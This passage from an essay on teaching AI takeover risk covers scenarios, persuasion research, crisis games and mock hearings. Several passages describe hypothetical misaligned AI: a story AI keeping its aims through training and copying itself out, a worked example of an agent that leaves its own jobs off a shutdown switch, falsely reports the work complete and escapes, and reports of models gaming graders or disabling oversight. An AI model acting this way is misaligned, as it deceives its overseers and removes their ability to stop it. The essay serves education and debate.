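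Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at almost everything moved from 2028 when the scenario was published to the end of 2030 by January 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the story, up from roughly 65 per cent in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) six months earlier. The forecasters were grading their own work, and the figure depends on which measurements they include. They admit a clear miss: in the story the Chinese government merges its AI companies in mid-2026, and they have seen no sign of that.

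### Two other ways to tell it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers leave it running on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematics, and it reasons partly in a form they cannot read. It works out how to keep its own aims through further training, gets copies of itself out of the company, earns money and finds people to help it. Later it releases a disease, and the survivors hand over more and more computing power because they need AI to find the cures.

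Yudkowsky and Soares give no year and tell readers not to take the steps in their story as a prediction. They claim to know only the ending, much as you can be sure a chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. This avoids the trouble AI 2027 had with its date, but it also makes the story harder to argue with. If a reader shows that one of Sable's moves wouldn't work, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a cleverer system would have found another. That reply is only as good as the argument in the rest of the book.

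*Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film of about eight minutes, deals with a different danger, autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on the subject. In the film, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against politicians and students. At the end, Russell speaks to the camera as himself and says that the technology already exists.

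The drones do exactly what their users want, so the film isn't about misalignment and won't explain AI takeover. It is a good model in other ways, because viewers grasp the mechanism within a minute and a real expert steps out of the story to say which part is real. But the film skips several steps. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that it assumes governments would mass-produce such drones, terrorists would get hold of large numbers and nobody would develop a defence. Russell and his colleagues wrote a reply, but a viewer who has only seen the film doesn't know that its assumptions are disputed.

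### What absorption does to readers

Lifland says that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. One psychological theory of why is transportation, which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) describe in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* as a state in which a story takes up a reader's attention, mental images and feelings. According to the theory, a reader in that state has less attention left for objections. The story's events can come to feel like the reader's own experiences, and the reader may adopt the opinions of characters they like.

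Green and Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed were more likely to agree afterwards with beliefs that the story suggested, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. When the researchers asked readers to circle anything that rang false, the more absorbed readers circled less. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already agreed with a story may become absorbed in it more easily.

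Stories have a small persuasive effect on average. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) published a meta-analysis of dozens of experiments in *Communication Monographs*. The correlation between being given a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but that figure came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 is roughly equivalent to 58 or 59 per cent of people given a story ending up leaning its way, compared with 41 or 42 per cent of people not given it. Fiction worked about as well as fact, and text about as well as video.

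Most of these figures compare reading a story with receiving no persuasive message, so they don't show that stories persuade people more than arguments do. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared stories with statistics in health campaigns and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. None of this research was about AI takeover, and a reader can finish AI 2027 convinced but unable to explain why Agent-4 turned against its makers.

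Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing a vivid AI scenario. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each was assigned at random to one of four short passages:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy
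- an emotional scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- an ordinary article from *WIRED* about preventing misuse of AI, which served as the comparison

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became very slightly more concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the passages. They liked Russell's explanation best. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another of naive extrapolation from a graph.

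Field suggests that the experts' views were part of settled outlooks that a short text couldn't shift. That could be true, but the experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two passages would need around 130 readers of each to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard's analysis. Asking people for their views before the reading as well as after it helps somewhat, though probably not enough. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one vivid passage will transform expert opinion.

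Field also found that 63 per cent of these experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the reasoning behind Carlsmith's fourth step. If many machine learning researchers don't know the idea, a scenario for the public has to make it clear through the events of the story.

### The writer's choices

A takeover scenario can name the years in which its events happen or leave them out. Dates let people check the story later. AI 2027 includes them for this reason, and a teacher can now give a class its sections on 2025 and 2026 and have students mark what came true. With dates, a writer also has to be consistent, because chips, factories and laws all take time. But people argue about the year and forget the mechanism, and the text ages quickly. For teaching, it is probably best to leave out the years and keep the intervals, such as "six months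 after the company lets the system check its own work". If a scenario does name a year, the writer's range of dates should be printed next to it.

AI 2027 has two endings. Its writers added the second because they wanted to see what success would look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem too sure of disaster. They tried to write a happy ending in which the world had plenty of time to solve alignment, but they couldn't come up with one whose politics they believed, and in the version they published humanity is lucky.

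Two endings can still give a misleading impression of balance. Both endings of AI 2027 follow from the same events up to October 2027, so neither reflects the view of a reader who doubts that AI will get that far. The Centre for Future Generations avoided this by varying the beginning as well. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, and cut the 512 possible combinations of answers down to five scenarios. It left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them, explaining that it did so because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures were unlikely, so the number of bad endings does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

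A hopeful ending also looks like a recommendation. AI 2027 includes a box explaining that its authors do not recommend the slowdown ending, and in July 2026 they published what they do recommend as *AI 2040: Plan A*.

A recorded incident is harder to dismiss than an invented one. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo, who was lead author of *AI 2027*, left out that scenario's fictional company and described the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He said that there were about a thousand of them, and that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger, with humans reduced to something like a board of directors. Senators could look up the attack and then decide whether his predictions followed from it.

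Real incidents have so far been too small to show a takeover, and dvd's students were unimpressed by this one. A writer therefore has to invent the later steps. It is probably best to put each invented event next to the most similar real one, and readers should be able to see which is which. AI 2027 does this in places. Where its fictional AI learns to please its graders without sharing their aims, a box describes how OpenAI caught one of its own models cheating on a grading system after the model had written "let's hack" in its working notes.

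**Human-like or mechanical language.** Critics worry that words such as "wants" and "thinks" mislead people about what AI is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes opinions. Americans read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in a human-like or a mechanical version. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do"; in the mechanical one, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

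The wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive. The study covered a single sitting, so its results don't rule out an effect from years of such language.

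The articles' subject mattered more. The 97 people who read about catastrophic risks came to see AI's effect on society as worse, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their opinion had changed than if it had not. They also lost confidence in safety testing, where the same ratio was 37. The results were inconclusive on losing control, the belief closest to AI takeover. The question about society was the same before and after reading, but the questions about control and testing were different, which could explain part of any change on those two.

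A writer can therefore choose words for clarity and worry less about persuasion. Verbs like "wants" are short, and a story without them is almost unreadable. But many of dvd's students insisted that AI wants nothing, and a character called Agent-4 that "likes succeeding at tasks" won't persuade them. One solution is to describe the behaviour once in mechanical terms ("in training, copies that finished the job got reinforced, whatever they had done to finish it") and say that "wants" is shorthand for this from then on. If the writer can't say what an observer would see when the AI "wants" something, the argument has a gap.

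Some scenarios mark which parts rest on evidence and which are guesses. AI 2027 has boxes where its authors become less confident. In the box at the end of 2026, they explain that the forecast up to that point rests largely on extending existing trends and that what follows is much less predictable. In the October 2027 box, they compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The Centre for Future Generations puts its assumptions before each story, where readers can reject them before getting absorbed.

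As with a film clip, marking each doubtful step should work better than one warning at the start. It may also weaken the absorption that made the story worth writing. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on a takeover scenario. When the aim is comprehension, losing some absorption is acceptable.

### One sentence, rewritten

Many leaflets and talks include a sentence like "Once AI becomes smarter than us, it will escape our control and take over the world." It names no actor and gives no reason, so a reader can only believe it or not. The passage below makes the same claim step by step.

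> A software company trains an AI agent to look after its computers. The training rewards finished jobs and penalises false reports, but the graders catch only some of the false reports. The agent learns to finish jobs and to avoid only the kinds of false report that graders catch. Soon it does more in a day than the staff can read, so they have an older AI system check its work. One day they ask the agent to install a switch that can stop every agent in the company. It doesn't install the switch on the machines that run its own longest jobs, since a stopped job is an unfinished one, but it reports that the work is complete. The older system approves the report. The company sells the agent to hospitals, banks and power stations. When the staff discover the gap a year later, the agent has already copied itself to machines they don't control. They could stop it only by shutting down networks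 that hospitals need. Ministers put off the decision while more and more services come to depend on the agent, and eventually nobody can stop it.

The agent in the scenario never becomes conscious or hates anyone, and it doesn't have to be exceptionally intelligent. A table under the passage can show how well supported each step is.

| Step | Standing | How to check or dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do more software work than staff can read | Recorded | Kokotajlo told senators that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies |
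| The agent learns what the graders can see, not what they meant | Recorded in small cases | Compare the agent that kept going to the coin's old position |
| It leaves its own jobs off the switch | Inference | Models have disabled oversight in tests, but after instructions to reach a goal "at all costs" |
| The older system approves the report | Assumption | Why did the company have no human auditor? |
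| It copies itself elsewhere and nobody notices for a year | Guess | Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to intervene well before this |
| Nobody can ever stop it | Guess, and the weakest step | No recorded case comes close |

The passage is less likely to come true than the sentence it replaces, because every added detail can turn out wrong. But the details help readers who disagree find out where they disagree, which gives them a good place to start a discussion. For example, one reader may accept everything up to the switch but dispute the fifth of Carlsmith's steps, arguing that any real hospital would have a backup.

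Before using such a passage, the writer should show it to someone who doubts the whole argument and ask which row of the table they would dispute first. If their objection isn't in the table, the writer has left out a step.

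## Running a crisis game

A reader who trusts hospitals to have a backup is disputing the fifth of Carlsmith's steps, that people will fail to stop the AI in time. A crisis game suits that reader better than a story because players can try to stop the AI themselves. How hard they find it depends on the rules and on the facilitator, who makes up much of the world during play. Anyone planning such a game can borrow from three existing ones: Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's game based on AI 2027, and RAND's "Day After" exercises.

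### Intelligence Rising, turn by turn

Players of Intelligence Rising usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In the eight-player version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, the governments of China and the United States each had a president and a defence minister, while Tencent and Google's owner Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), organisers have since used companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they add another company if there are enough players.

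A turn stands for two years and goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate, in front of everyone or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be anything the players can describe, such as new visas for researchers, a treaty, a bribe or a naval blockade. With only two actions, a government that is worried about unemployment, disinformation and China has to leave something out.
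3. Each team assigns its AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer.
4. All the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep policy actions or research secret.
5. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, tells secret results only to the teams concerned, and describes the new state of the world.

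The facilitator tracks each team's budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power, which affect whether its actions work. For example, if the Chinese team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and a dice roll. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The United States holds an election every second turn, which the facilitator settles with another roll after considering how the country is doing.

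The game usually ends when at least one team reaches the top of the technology tree and can deploy what the designers call radically transformative AI. In almost every game, the facilitator asks that team whether it would rather wait. A dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the final turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

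No rulebook covers everything players think of, so the facilitator has to rule on the spot. For example, when American players try to nationalise a technology company, they may have to pass an extra dice roll that stands for opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The facilitators let Chinese players do it more easily. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators have differed somewhat in how they handle nationalisation and how they decide whether the final AI is safe.

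As a rule of thumb, Avin and colleagues tell players that about one in ten of their actions should be one they think the real person in their role would have only a 10 per cent chance of taking. This deals with a problem Lifland noticed in AI 2027, where always choosing the most likely event made the future too calm.

### The AI 2027 game

In the AI Futures Project's game, one participant plays the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising the AI is mostly a product that the teams compete to build. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), the AI researcher Steven Adler describes spending an afternoon in that role. About a dozen people sat round a conference table, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the game in 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months,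 and the AI became more capable at the pace set out in the team's written scenario.

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. Adler then had to pursue those values while the other players pursued their own characters' goals.

This is a good way to teach the fourth step of the argument. A player who has an ordinary aim, and realises that the other players may switch him off before he achieves it, doesn't need to hate them to see the problem. But a person plays the AI, and brings a person's cunning and love of winning to the role. Students like dvd's, who think that AI wants nothing, could fairly object that the organiser has assumed what needed proving.

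Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. A facilitator can compensate by ruling generously on the AI player's moves, but players then can't tell whether they lost because of a good plan or a generous ruling.

Local groups run the game as well. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts the story in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Turns last about half an hour and cover one to three months, so a session of three to four hours covers two years at most. The organisers say players will build "the most plausible branch of the future we can". That promises too much, because the game starts by assuming that such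 an AI has been built, which is the first step of the argument.

### RAND's two-hour exercises

A "Day After" exercise takes two hours, and the players don't have to prepare. In the one RAND calls Robot Insurgency, ten to sixteen people sit as a committee of the National Security Council, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A specialist briefs the players, and they discuss courses of action their staffs have supposedly drawn up.

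The game has only two turns. In the first, players face a massive cyberattack by an unknown attacker. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's networks for unknown reasons. Over four runs, the response players wanted depended on whom they blamed, because the right response to China was incompatible with the right response to terrorists or to an AI. Many players also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

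The players get the same news in the second turn whatever they recommended in the first, and the exercise ends with their advice to the president. They therefore don't see the consequences of their decisions, but they also don't leave believing that the exercise has shown them how an AI crisis ends.

The short format has let RAND run many of these games. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours per run, equivalent to thirteen or fourteen people playing for two hours. RAND has since run hundreds. According to its Robot Insurgency report, players thought that in a crisis the government would need a quick way to trace an attack, infrastructure that can survive one, and a plan written beforehand. RAND did not set out to measure what the players learned.

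Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version of the game, "and it just doesn't work". Even an abbreviated version takes about three hours. He is probably right about his own game, because treaties, thefts and grudges need several turns to build up. An organiser with only a two-hour class can still run an exercise like RAND's, but the students will discuss a crisis without seeing how it develops.

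| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 game | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four to five hours | Three to four hours | Two hours |
| Usual number of players | 8 to 12 | About 12 | 10 to 16 |
| Time simulated | 10 to 14 years | Up to two years | About a week |
| What settles the AI's behaviour | Dice at the end | Dice at the start, then a player | A script |
| How it ends | With a safe or unsafe AI, or a war | With whatever the players and "Reality" produce | With advice to the president |

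### What the study of 43 games found

The study of 43 Intelligence Rising games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, records what three facilitators remembered and concluded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list as a limitation that all three helped design the game and co-wrote the study. The facilitators filled in a form after 17 of the games. For some of the others they could consult a report written for the client, and for the rest they relied on memory.

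The players weren't typical members of the public. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or AI governance. In 15 more, over half were training for such work, and in another 14 at least a couple of players were working or training in these fields. So at least 39 of the 43 games included players with some expertise. Five of the sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI.

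In the facilitators' experience, players came to accept that AI might transform the world quickly, became humbler about their own plans and understood other parties' motives better. The facilitators also noticed that players talked about privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns and about catastrophe later. They take this as a sign that the game broadens people's views. It may be, but the most dangerous systems come at the end of the technology tree, so players would talk about catastrophe later even if nobody had changed their mind.

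Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these observations impressions, and refer to a separate evaluation by Lara Mani and others, based on surveys and interviews with players. CSER says players answer questions before and after the game and that the resulting papers will appear "shortly". No such evaluation seems to have come out by December 2026. Until one does, Intelligence Rising is good evidence that busy people will spend an afternoon on AI risk, but not that they can explain the risk better afterwards.

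The Amsterdam university HvA interviewed players of a different AI game, a "megagame" with many teams. They often used the word "chaos", though not always as a complaint, and some said role-play helped them understand opposing views. These are players' opinions of their own learning, which can be wrong.

### Endings come from the rules

Suppose a facilitator runs 30 games in which dice make the AI misaligned two times out of three, or in about 20 games. If the players avert half of those disasters, 10 games end in an AI takeover, and the facilitator can truthfully report that a third of the games ended that way. Now suppose the dice make the AI misaligned only one time in three. The same players, playing equally well, get 5 takeovers out of 30. The difference comes entirely from the odds someone chose before the games began, and it would be the same whatever is true of real AI systems.

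The share of disasters that players avert is slightly more informative, since it depends on what they did. But it also depends on how difficult the facilitator made the game.

A game's rules can shape what players conclude about risk. In Intelligence Rising, every team that deploys an advanced AI in the last turn rolls for safety, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the risk of disaster is 30 per cent with one team, 51 per cent with two (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) and about 66 per cent with three. Players will conclude that races are dangerous, which may be true, but separate rolls assume that the systems fail independently. If every company uses similar methods and overlooks the same flaw, the systems will probably be safe or unsafe together, and a second one adds much less risk.

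The designers are open about some of these choices. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to keep the political situation familiar and partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. They say real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates. They also designed the game so that companies outrun governments unless governments act early, and they report that companies did so in most games. We learn from this that players mostly didn't act early when they could have, but the designers chose the consequence of acting late.

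World Climate, a mock negotiation about emissions, uses a computer model based on climate science to calculate the warming that would result from the players' pledges. Nobody has a comparable model of AI takeover, so a facilitator may have to decide outcomes by rolling dice, which is a poor substitute.

### What role-play can forecast

There is nevertheless good evidence that role-play can predict some things. *Role Thinking* (2011), by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, comes from the line of research that Avin and colleagues rely on. Green and Armstrong took nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel over river water, and asked people to choose from a list what the parties had decided. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Students who tried to imagine themselves in the parties' places were right 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduates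 who did the same were right 31 per cent of the time. When groups of students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

That is a large improvement, though the role-players were still wrong in two cases out of five. The experiments also tested only what people with conflicting interests decide in a situation that people know how to describe. A crisis game might therefore give a reasonable idea of what a committee would do after an ambiguous warning about an AI. Role-players can't predict whether the AI will be misaligned, because none of them makes that decision. And no student can play a superintelligence the way a student can play a nurse.

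Players' decisions deserve more attention than how the games end. The most striking decision in the 43 games is that no team delayed deploying an advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game and many players worked on AI risk. This is easy to overinterpret, though, because the rules gave teams conditions for winning and the choice came on the last turn of a long afternoon. One of HvA's interviewees remarked on how easily morals slip when players have material goals to achieve. Real executives have material goals too, but they pursue them for much longer than an afternoon.

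Decisions also reflect who is playing. The facilitators saw players portray the Chinese government as steady and at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might "win" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But most of the players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The facilitators were largely observing how Westerners who care about AI safety imagine a careful government, which isn't much evidence about how the Chinese government would behave.

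### Online games and games run by AI

Intelligence Rising moved online during the pandemic, using shared slides and the chat service Discord. The facilitators found that online players were less inventive and more likely to answer emails. The many private conversations also made it harder for the facilitators to keep track of the story. Players can also misunderstand the rules. In one online game, the player in charge of Alphabet wanted to develop advanced AI secretly, but didn't understand how secret moves worked and did it openly. China attacked the company, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

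Simpler exercises lose less when they are run online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that "decision games", in which a facilitator presents a situation and asks players what they would do and why, work about as well online as in person and take only an hour or two. A decision game is probably the better choice for a class that has to meet remotely.

Some organisers have replaced the facilitator with a language model, which makes games far cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project has looked for a developer to build an online version of its game that millions of people might eventually play, with language models in the other roles. Contrary Research has a game inspired by AI 2027 in which five teams submit their moves privately each round and an AI "game master" determines what happens next. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*,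 describes a prototype that uses language models in war games and is intended to let intelligence officers try out new ways of working.

Contrary Research tells players that its game has no dice or luck and that outcomes depend on the quality of their strategy. This may not be an advantage, because when dice decide whether an AI is misaligned, players can ask what the odds were and disagree with them. A language model's rulings also depend on assumptions about how likely an AI is to escape or a treaty to hold, but those assumptions come from its training and players can't look them up. The model may well also rule differently on the same moves, so an organiser who uses one should run the same set of moves through it ten times before the event and count how often the world ends.

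### What goes wrong

Missing expertise is easy to spot because players keep asking the facilitator what their characters are allowed to do, and the facilitator soon ends up making their decisions for them. Government teams in Intelligence Rising often struggled to think of effective regulations even with experts at most tables, so groups without experts will need help. The easiest solution is RAND's, in which imaginary staff supply the options. A facilitator can print three or four possible actions on each role card and leave room for players to invent others. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to talk through the role.

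A dominant player, often someone who has played before, also causes trouble. He speaks for several roles, and the others wait to hear what he thinks before they write anything down. Having teams make their moves secretly and at the same time helps, because each team has to commit before it hears from him. Small teams help too, and the most common team size in Intelligence Rising is two or three people.

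Some players are quiet because they have nothing to do. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried adding teams that neither built advanced AI nor governed those who did, but these teams had few useful actions and hardly affected the result. Ana, who got bored as a junior minister, had the same problem. Every role needs at least one power that the other players want, such as control over the electricity supply or a vote that can block a treaty.

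Facilitators find it hardest to notice when they are leading the players, because to them it feels like explaining. One sign is that players change course more often after the facilitator's remarks than after another team's moves. Another is that every surprise makes matters worse. At the Paris session that TIME attended, the moderator, Gruetzemacher, told players who had spent nothing on safety that an AI catastrophe was a matter of when, not if, but that the world might stand a chance if they found a way to work together. They kept racing, and an AI eventually wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. Gruetzemacher said he hoped that players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

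A campaigner can reasonably want that, but it differs from wanting players to understand a dispute. TIME's reporter noted that the designers' view, that very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous, is "baked into the game's rules". A facilitator who wants to be fair can announce the odds before each roll and write them on the wall. Professional war games sometimes have a "white cell", a group whose only job is to decide the results of players' moves, so that nobody suspects the facilitator of steering. At a small event, one person who doubts the takeover argument could do this job.

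When a game runs short of time, organizers rush through the last turn in ten minutes and skip the debriefing. People can also mistake the effects of the schedule for a finding about the real world. In Intelligence Rising, players representing China and the United States often start negotiating near the end, and under time pressure they usually fail to reach a satisfactory agreement. Real negotiators might also run out of time, but not because a game session is ending. It is better to drop a whole turn than to hurry through all of them, and to announce beforehand when play will stop, whatever is happening in the game.

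### The debriefing

In the game designed by Avin and colleagues, the debriefing starts as soon as play ends. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players judge how well their characters met their goals. They also say which developments surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator chose or resolved actions. The designers consider the debriefing crucial because it exposes gaps in the facilitator's knowledge and helps players absorb what they have learned.

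The procedure below keeps those steps and adds some on comprehension. It takes about 45 minutes after a four-hour game and half an hour after a short one.

1. Players put away their role cards, change seats and use their own names. This isn't only a courtesy. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people interpreted the same briefing differently depending on the role they had, so somebody who has been defending China all afternoon may need a moment to stop.
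2. The facilitator reveals every secret move and hidden roll. Players are often astonished at this point, and they can't discuss causes sensibly until they know what happened.
3. Players say what surprised them and whether their characters got what they wanted.
4. The group picks two or three turning points and decides what caused each one. It may have been a player's choice, a roll of the dice, a written rule or a ruling by the facilitator.
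5. The facilitator reverses one important roll and asks how the game would have gone. If the AI's values had come out well, would anybody have behaved differently?
6. Everyone writes two or three sentences on why the AI did what it did, and a few people read theirs aloud. This is where the man next to Ana would have written that it hated us, and somebody could have put him right.
7. The facilitator names the steps of the argument that the game took for granted and gives the best objection to each. After the AI 2027 game, for instance, players should hear that Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have many chances to intervene before an AI gets anywhere near the position it held at the table.
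8. Players write down the rulings they thought were wrong, and the facilitator reads these before running the game again.

Most facilitators will be tempted to skip the fourth and seventh steps because those steps make the game less impressive. Without them, players are likely to remember the game's ending as if it were a research finding.

Debriefing has better evidence behind it than anything else in this procedure. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 people, many of them from medical and other professional training. Debriefing improved performance by about 25 per cent on average compared with control groups. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which means that an average person who had a debriefing did better than about three-quarters of those who had none. Debriefing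 helped individuals and teams to a similar degree, and worked about as well after simulations as after real events.

Those studies mostly measured how well people did a job, where trainers knew what good work looked like. An argument about AI takeover has no agreed answer to train towards, so debriefing could improve comprehension less. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that debriefings worked better when the participants, the purpose of the discussion and the outcome measured all matched. A group that spends its 45 minutes on who betrayed whom will probably get better at the game. An organiser who wants people to be able to explain how an AI could escape human control needs to have them practise explaining it in that time.

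## Running a mock committee

Participants in a mock committee spend most of their time explaining their reasoning, whereas players in a crisis game usually aren't asked to explain how an AI could escape human control until the debriefing. Witnesses give reasons to people who may vote against them, and they can argue about whether the danger exists, which most crisis games take for granted. The format therefore suits an audience that doubts the takeover argument. But somebody has to make that argument, and no role in the exercise that Rahmati and Shamsi published through Oklahoma State University involves making it.

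### The Oklahoma hearing

The exercise has five phases. In the first, students discuss what they already think about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and listen to an interview in which a professor uses a robot and a ladder to explain the alignment problem. In the second, they watch part of a talk by Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. They also summarise an article on the risks and opportunities of AGI and receive their roles. In the third, they hold the hearing. In the fourth, they discuss who argued well, and in the fifth, they give their own opinion in a letter, podcast, essay or news segment.

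The imagined state House committee has to consider whether to regulate the development of AGI or let companies proceed without restrictions. A chair introduces the subject, calls the speakers and puts one question to each side. There are ten other roles:

| Against regulation | For regulation |
|---|---|
| AGI researcher: rules will slow progress | Untitled role: AGI will destroy jobs |
| OpenAI representative: the benefits are evident and the risks speculative | Legal scholar: AGI tools can violate copyright |
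| Economic analyst: AGI will bring growth and new jobs | Privacy representative: companies will exploit personal data |
| Environmentalist: AGI can help with climate change | Cybersecurity expert: criminals will get hold of it |
| Doctor: AGI will improve medicine | Arts representative: artists will lose ownership and income |

In their introduction, Rahmati and Shamsi mention scholars who warn that AGI could become hostile to humans and threaten our existence. One of the first discussion questions is whether students expect a time when people can no longer control AGI. The interview is about experts' warnings, and one of the two prompts for the summary is about what the future may hold for humankind. In the hearing, though, none of the five speakers for regulation has to raise loss of control or extinction. The cybersecurity expert comes closest, but is worried about criminals who use AI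 that follows their instructions. The OpenAI representative is told to call concerns about risk speculative, so may rebut an argument that no witness has made. The debriefing questions are about which speakers were persuasive and whether students agreed with their roles.

A student can therefore complete all five phases and still think the danger is an AI that turns hostile, which is what the man next to Ana thought. Rahmati and Shamsi mainly wanted students to define AGI, weigh its benefits and risks, and argue about regulation. Their exercise is a reasonable way to do that, but an organiser who wants to teach existential risk has to change it.

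The format has other weaknesses. Ten speeches of three to five minutes take 30 to 50 minutes, and Rahmati and Shamsi suggest 45 minutes for the whole hearing, so the speakers barely have time to answer one another. The committee never votes. The question is also so broad that each speaker can talk about a different law. The legal scholar wants to protect copyright and the doctor wants better medicine, and both could get what they want.

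### What a bill adds

Students argue more precisely when they have a text in front of them. In July 2026, 98 teenagers representing all 50 US states met in a replica of the Senate chamber in Boston to write rules for AI in schools. MeriTalk SLG's *Students from all 50 states draft national K-12 AI framework* (2026) dates the event to 17–19 July, and NPR's *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school* (2026) describes the weekend. School leaders had picked the students, who argued for their own opinions. They split into subcommittees and turned dozens of proposals into a single bill.

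One subcommittee proposed that schools teach AI literacy as soon as they introduce devices. A senator from California objected that teachers already had too few resources, and one from Tennessee asked how poor schools would pay, so the students required federal money. They also had to decide what a school chatbot should do when a student asks it for emotional support. Several wanted the conversation to stay private. Dylan Dornack of Iowa argued that the chatbot must alert a human if the student was in crisis, and the senate eventually agreed that it should tell school officials.

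Ethan Liu of West Virginia had prepared a speech against the bill because some amendments restricted students' use of AI while others seemed to give teachers wide discretion over it. At the last minute the organisers let the students fix a few of the inconsistencies. Liu changed his vote, and the bill passed 82–16. *The Students First Act*, as published by AASA, the school superintendents' association that co-hosted the event, still has a clause protecting teachers' "professional judgment" in their own classrooms, so some of the tension remains.

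The vote shows that the students agreed on a text, but it doesn't show that they knew more about AI than they had on Friday. Still, they probably wouldn't have run into the funding problem if they had only debated whether AI in schools needs rules. Students don't have time to draft a bill in a 90-minute class, so the teacher should bring a short one.

### What arguing a side does to the arguer

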